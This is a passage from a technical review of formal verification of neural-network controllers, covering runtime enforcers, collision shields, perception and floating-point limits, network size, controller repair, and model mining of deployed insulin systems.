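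The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Of the 210 crashes, 200 came from adversarial networks, which the organisers had rewarded for crashing and which did so in every run. The ordinary networks crashed 10 times in 200 runs, always on a three-lane road. On a single lane, the case that Prebet and colleagues studied, the ordinary network never crashed with or without the enforcer. The more informative result there is how far the car travelled in 100 simulated seconds, with one decision per second:

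| Rule | Ordinary network | Adversarial network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 km | 0.08 km, ending in a crash |
| Slow down if the gap is below a worst-case distance | 0.08 km | 1.34 km |
| Slow down if the gap is below the safe distance at present speeds | 0.89 km | 1.47 km |
| The same, and speed up if the gap is much larger | 1.44 km | 1.47 km |

The worst-case rule assumes that the controlled car is at top speed and the car ahead is stationary. When used with the ordinary network, the rule slowed the car until no other car was in view. The enforcer then switched off, and the network let the car roll to a stop after about 80 metres. The last rule fixed this, but it changed 40% of the network's actions, so two hand-written rules controlled a large share of the driving.

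The single crash with the enforcer happened on the three-lane road with an adversarial network. The simulator reports only the four nearest cars ahead. When all four were in other lanes, the enforcer could not detect the next car in the controlled car's lane until the controlled car had overtaken one of the four. With one decision per second, that was too late. Another 50 runs at two decisions per second produced no crashes. Detection is also limited on a single-lane road, because the simulator reports cars only up to 200 metres away, which Bombarda and colleagues note can be less than the safe distance.

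They also verified their rules with a model checker, but they proved only that the enforcer outputs "slower" whenever the gap is too short. Prebet and colleagues found that, for the supplied networks, this command only lowers the target speed and may not slow the car. Proving that the cars stay apart would require a model of how they move, which KeYmaera X handled in the other study.

Two other studies rely on statistics. In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) wrote their own controller for the car and used repeated simulation to estimate how well it withstands disturbances. In *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, Vu (2025), who helped write the ABZ problem, used a formal model as a shield around a trained highway network and found in simulation that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety made it safer. Such estimates can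 cover traffic that is too complicated for a proof, but like the 1,000 clean runs, they depend on the simulated traffic.

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) built a shield that needs no envelope. At each decision, it checks the network's actions in ranked order, exploring what could happen before the next decision, and accepts the first action that keeps the time to collision (the distance between the cars divided by their closing speed) at two seconds or more. They report that the shield prevented collisions and only slightly reduced the distance travelled.

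Their two-second limit matches Japanese and UN guidance on when a driver needs to take emergency action, but it is not an invariant. Suppose the controlled car is travelling at 20 metres per second, with a 20-metre gap to a car ahead that has slowed to 12 metres per second. The time to collision is 20 / 8 = 2.5 seconds, which satisfies the limit. If the car ahead keeps braking at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after another 9 metres. The controlled car then has 29 metres to stop but needs 40 at its guaranteed braking rate of 5 metres per second squared. The shield would have no safe action available at its next decision, whereas the envelope would have required braking earlier.

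## What remains unchecked in a neural controller

If engineers retrain the motorway network until NCubeV finds no state in which the network outputs a forbidden action, the proof covers every trip in the model. But it assumes that the network receives the true positions and speeds, that the car's chip computes what the verifier computed, that nobody changes the network afterwards, and that the car and the traffic behave as the model describes. A hand-written control law or a human driver also depends on some of these assumptions, so they count against the neural controller only where the replacement makes them harder to meet.

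### Perception

The envelope lets the car hold 20 metres per second if the gap exceeds 40 metres. A car that relies on a camera doesn't measure the gap. A second network estimates it from the picture. If $s$ is the true state, $\hat s$ the estimate and $g$ the controller, the condition for safety is

$$I(s) \rightarrow P(s, g(\hat s))$$

but NCubeV checks it with $s$ in place of $\hat s$. If the true gap is 38 metres and the estimate is 42, a controller that passed the check may hold its speed when it should slow down.

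To include the camera in the proof, engineers would need a formula describing every image it could produce with a car 38 metres ahead, in any light and weather. The requirement "recognises a pedestrian" has the same problem. The network's input is a grid of brightness values, so a verifier would need a formula that is true of exactly those grids that show a pedestrian. Nobody has written such a formula, and it would itself recognise pedestrians, making the network largely unnecessary. In *Operational Safety Verification of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a dissertation on checking systems in use, Lamrani (2020) notes that some requirements can only be stated in natural language.

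Verifiers of image networks usually check a substitute called robustness. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, defines a network $N$ as robust at an image $x$ if

$$\text{for all } x': \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(N(x')) = \mathrm{class}(N(x))$$

so that no small change to the image changes the answer. A computer can check this, but a network that labels every image "empty road" passes perfectly. The check also covers only the neighbourhood of one stored image at a time, and the car will meet other images.

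A bound on the sensor's error is more useful to a controller. With the error limits used earlier, the car can hold its speed at a measured gap of 45.8 metres instead of 40, and the proof covers the car and its camera together. But for a camera, the bound has to come from tests. If 3,000 independent test images show no error above the bound, engineers can be 95% confident that at most one image in 1,000 exceeds it. At ten images a second, that could still mean one such error every 100 seconds. The bound may also fail in other conditions, as the larger night-time errors in the FAA's runway study suggest. As with radar, a bound on distance error doesn't help if the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

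Hand-written controllers have crashed aircraft because of bad sensor readings. The Boeing 737 Max had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was very high. According to Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta in *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces*, MCAS moved the tail's stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees or for at most 9.26 seconds. These limits did not prevent crashes when the reading was wrong. Lamrani attributes three incidents, two of them fatal, to sensor failures. In the third, an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped override MCAS.

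Human drivers also misjudge distances and overlook pedestrians, and nobody has a formula for human vision either. Replacing a hand-written control law with a network that uses the same radar makes sensing errors no worse, but also replacing the radar with a camera introduces an error that is much harder to bound.

### Arithmetic

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, which can have endless digits. A chip keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. A chip that kept three digits would compute 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. Real chips commonly keep about seven or sixteen digits, but even the small cruise network performs nearly 2,000 additions per command. Software that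 runs additions in parallel may not always use the same order.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to find images at which a verifier had wrongly declared a network robust. The software that ran the network gave a different label to a nearby image. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built image classifiers to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the calculation. One labelled 98% of test images correctly at one precision and almost none at another. Every verifier they tested missed at least some of the hidden behaviour.

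Rounding seems much less dangerous in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested a certifier that other researchers had proved correct for exact arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers, it issued false certificates, but only for changes to the image of between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The usual limits for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, and at those limits a search of the test images found no false certificate. Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding, which lowered each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. After that, at least 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the three networks' certificates were false. Rounding is therefore a greater risk for engineers who buy a network from a supplier they don't trust than for those who train their own.

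None of these networks was a controller. In a controller, rounding matters where two scores are nearly equal. If braking scores higher than holding speed by one part in a hundred million in exact arithmetic, rounding on the chip may reverse the order, so that the controller holds speed even in a state where the envelope permits only braking. One remedy is to require that braking lead by a clear margin wherever holding speed is forbidden, and to show that rounding cannot erase that margin. Murray's new certifier does this for classifiers. It calculates the largest deviation that rounding could cause and accepts an image only if the top score's lead is large enough that this deviation could not change the result. The certifier takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false.

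Another remedy is to verify what actually runs. *TorchLean* (2026) uses a single definition of the network for both running and verifying it, which avoids errors from converting it between formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies general software verifiers to the network's code and provides 912 code samples for testing them. For example, the output of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the sigmoid, never falls as its input rises in exact arithmetic, but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. This could invalidate a proof that a controller never brakes less as the gap shrinks. Szász and colleagues believe that a reliable verifier would have to follow the exact precision and order of operations on the target machine, so engineers would have to repeat the check for a new chip.

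Rounding also makes it hard to tell whether a counterexample is genuine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. The organisers could therefore, in principle, have counted one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as both correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the limits exactly and computed the output with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

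Hand-written control laws run on the same kinds of chip as neural networks, so they have rounding errors too. But a PID law has only three terms, so engineers can work out the worst error by hand, and VeriPhy's monitor already allows for it. A human driver doesn't have this rounding problem, but there is also no proof about how the driver will behave. Software other than neural networks can also behave differently under test. Lamrani recalls that Volkswagen fitted cars with a device that let them improperly meet US emissions standards during regulatory testing.

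### Network size

The cruise network's 100 ReLU units have up to $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) on–off patterns. Within one pattern the network is linear, so linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear conditions, quickly determines whether the network can produce a forbidden output under that pattern.

The difficulty is finding the right pattern. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that the problem is NP-complete for linear conditions, even if the network uses fixed-precision numbers. A computer can confirm a proposed violation quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The exact methods in use can take exponential time, though NP-completeness does not prove that this is unavoidable. Good tools often rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, which is how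 they verify the cruise network in seconds. Still, rounding a network's weights to fit a smaller chip won't necessarily make the check easy.

In the 2026 competition for complete control loops, the largest network that a tool proved safe had 500 units, and the limit was probably about the same in 2025. NCubeV finished checking the 512-unit motorway network in the 2025 study, but found it unsafe.

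Tools can verify much larger image networks, but the properties they check are narrower. A typical task in Ladner and colleagues' competition specifies one image, a limit on how much it may change, and a time limit. A proof about a controller has to cover the whole range of states from which the car might act, and what happens next. Success with a large image classifier is therefore little evidence that a controller of the same size can be verified. Ladner and colleagues call verification an open problem even for networks on their own.

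Engineers can keep the controller small, as Prebet and colleagues did with their second motorway network. When a task needs a large network, a runtime monitor is the better option.

Hand-written control laws are usually much smaller than neural networks, which makes them easier to check exactly. This advantage disappears if the law is a long program with thousands of branches. A human driver cannot be checked exactly at all. A driving test samples a small number of situations, and examiners assume that the driver will manage the rest.

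### Repair and retraining

When a check fails, engineers usually retrain the network, which may fix one fault and cause another. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a care robot that must reach a patient's bed after an alarm. The robot succeeds from almost everywhere but wastes time when it starts in the kitchen. An ordinary repair might teach it to leave the kitchen but make it fail when it starts in the living room.

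The method divides the possible starting states into regions. Verisig, the tool that turns a network into a hybrid system, proves which regions already lead to success, and the method protects those. It then repairs the failing regions one at a time by making random changes to the weights and scoring the resulting simulated runs. A barrier in the score keeps the search away from changes that would break a protected region. At the end, Verisig checks the regions again.

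Lu and colleagues tested this method on an underwater vehicle and on the underpowered car that has to climb a hill. The protected regions consistently passed the second check. The method repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for the underwater vehicle, but only 23.5% for the car. Because one controller may not succeed from every starting state, Lu and colleagues accept partial repair as long as it preserves everything already proven.

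The protection covers only regions that Verisig can prove safe, and its conservative analysis misses some safe regions. If every sampled run from a region succeeds but the proof fails, the region is neither protected nor listed for repair, and a change to the weights could cause runs from it to fail. Preserving everything that worked would require a more exact verifier or smaller regions.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair controllers without changing the weights. They train the controllers in the ordinary way, but the finished controllers are circuits of yes-or-no logic. Each circuit divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and gives one command for each cell, so a repair can change the command in one cell without affecting the others. The circuits also need no floating-point multiplication, which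 removes a major source of rounding differences.

The repair method, ReachECO, calculates the reachable set one cycle at a time. When the set touches an unsafe state, the software looks for a different command that avoids it. If there is none, as with the earlier car that had 73 metres left and needed 75 to stop, the software goes back one cycle and looks for a command that keeps the car safe for two cycles, then three, and so on. Different failures may call for different commands in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all. The changed commands can lead to new states, so the software recalculates the set from the earliest cycle affected. If the set stops growing without touching an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model for unlimited time.

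Kresse and colleagues compared this with other repairs on a car following another at constant speed. All the methods in the table knew in advance from which states a crash was unavoidable:

| Repair | Safety proven afterwards? | Average time | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO on a circuit controller | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining a circuit controller | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining an ordinary network, with NCubeV | Yes | 29 minutes | 47.8% |
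| Adding a patch to an ordinary network | No | 88 s, for the repair alone | 1.2% |

The last row shows a risk of patching, because the added parts gave the network a structure that NCubeV could not process, so engineers had no proof for the smallest repair. The comparison also somewhat favours patches, because the ordinary network was safer to begin with. In a separate test without advance knowledge of which crashes were unavoidable, further reinforcement learning produced no controller free of unsafe runs, and sometimes the car drove much worse. Under the same restriction, ReachECO repaired all five of its controllers in about 19 seconds each, with braking as the only alternative command.

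ReachECO also certified three circuit controllers for spacecraft docking, the problem that no tool in the 2026 competition could solve. The certification covered a larger starting region than the competition's and extended all the way to the docking point. One controller needed no changes, one needed changes to 5 cells, and the third needed changes to 3,309, less than 0.001% of the total. This suggests that choosing a type of controller that is easy to verify can achieve more than a faster tool, though it does not prove the competition's own docking network safe, because that is a different controller. All the systems tested had only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues regard larger systems as the main remaining problem.

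Engineers can usually repair a hand-written control law more locally than a neural one, as with the earlier rule for bends. A local edit can still change behaviour elsewhere, because the machine reaches different states afterwards. Human operators also change through training, habit and staff turnover, and nobody repeats a full assessment after each change.

### Changes after release

Even an unchanged network can lose its guarantee because brakes wear, sensors age and traffic changes. One way to detect this is to build a new model from records of the system in use and compare it with the model in the safety argument. Lamrani and colleagues do this by mining a hybrid automaton, which means inferring its modes, equations and transitions from recorded inputs and outputs.

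The example is an artificial pancreas, a device that measures glucose and controls an insulin pump. The software first looks for abrupt changes in the records, which may mark a switch between modes. It then groups similar switches, finds the condition that triggers each group, and fits equations to the system's behaviour between switches. It initially split the record into 12 segments, then identified the three modes they came from. It also recovered the rule for the insulin rate in one of the modes.

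Finally, a reachability tool calculates which states the mined model can reach, and engineers compare these with the states the manufacturer's model can reach:

| States the mined model can reach | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Include all of the manufacturer's, and none are unsafe | Safe |
| Miss some of the manufacturer's, and none are unsafe | Uncertain; collect more data |
| Include unsafe states, but within the error of the mining | Uncertain |
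| Include unsafe states beyond that error | Unsafe |

The first verdict is less secure than it sounds, since a model fitted to past records can be wrong about states that never occurred in them. The second is uncertain because the records may not include a mode that the device seldom uses. Lamrani and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work. They also assume noise-free records, and they had to simulate the insulin levels in the body for their one subject. In the abstract they report a clear safety violation, but their comparison shows only a minimal difference between the two models.

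For the dissertation, Lamrani obtained three months of records from 60 people who used the Medtronic MiniMed 670G, a commercial insulin system. The mined model matched the early records but not the later ones. Lamrani suspects that the controller was retuning itself. A patent application by the manufacturer describes a component that can multiply the controller's three constants by $1 + \alpha$ at the end of each time window, but according to Lamrani, the certification documents do not mention it. When $\alpha$ could vary, the model reproduced 200 minutes of one user's records. This match is suggestive, but an extra adjustable number makes any model easier to fit, and Lamrani writes that the result needs further investigation.

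The controller in this case was a PID law, so controllers other than neural networks can also depart from the documents. Mining may work better for PID laws than for neural networks, because the software fits fairly simple equations, which would describe a network's commands poorly. With a neural controller, engineers already have the network, so they could limit mining to the plant.

For the motorway car, records might show that full braking now slows it at 4.6 metres per second squared instead of 5. The stopping distance from 20 metres per second would rise from 40 metres to 43.5, and every gap the envelope requires at that speed would grow by 3.5 metres. Engineers would have to widen the envelope's distances and check the network again. But a network that always brakes gently produces no records of full braking, so brake wear could remain hidden until an emergency. Occasional brake tests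 would provide those records.

A hand-written control law with the same inputs would not detect the brake wear either. A human driver might notice that the pedal feels soft and leave more room, but neither the law nor the five-input network can do this unless engineers add a measurement of the brakes.
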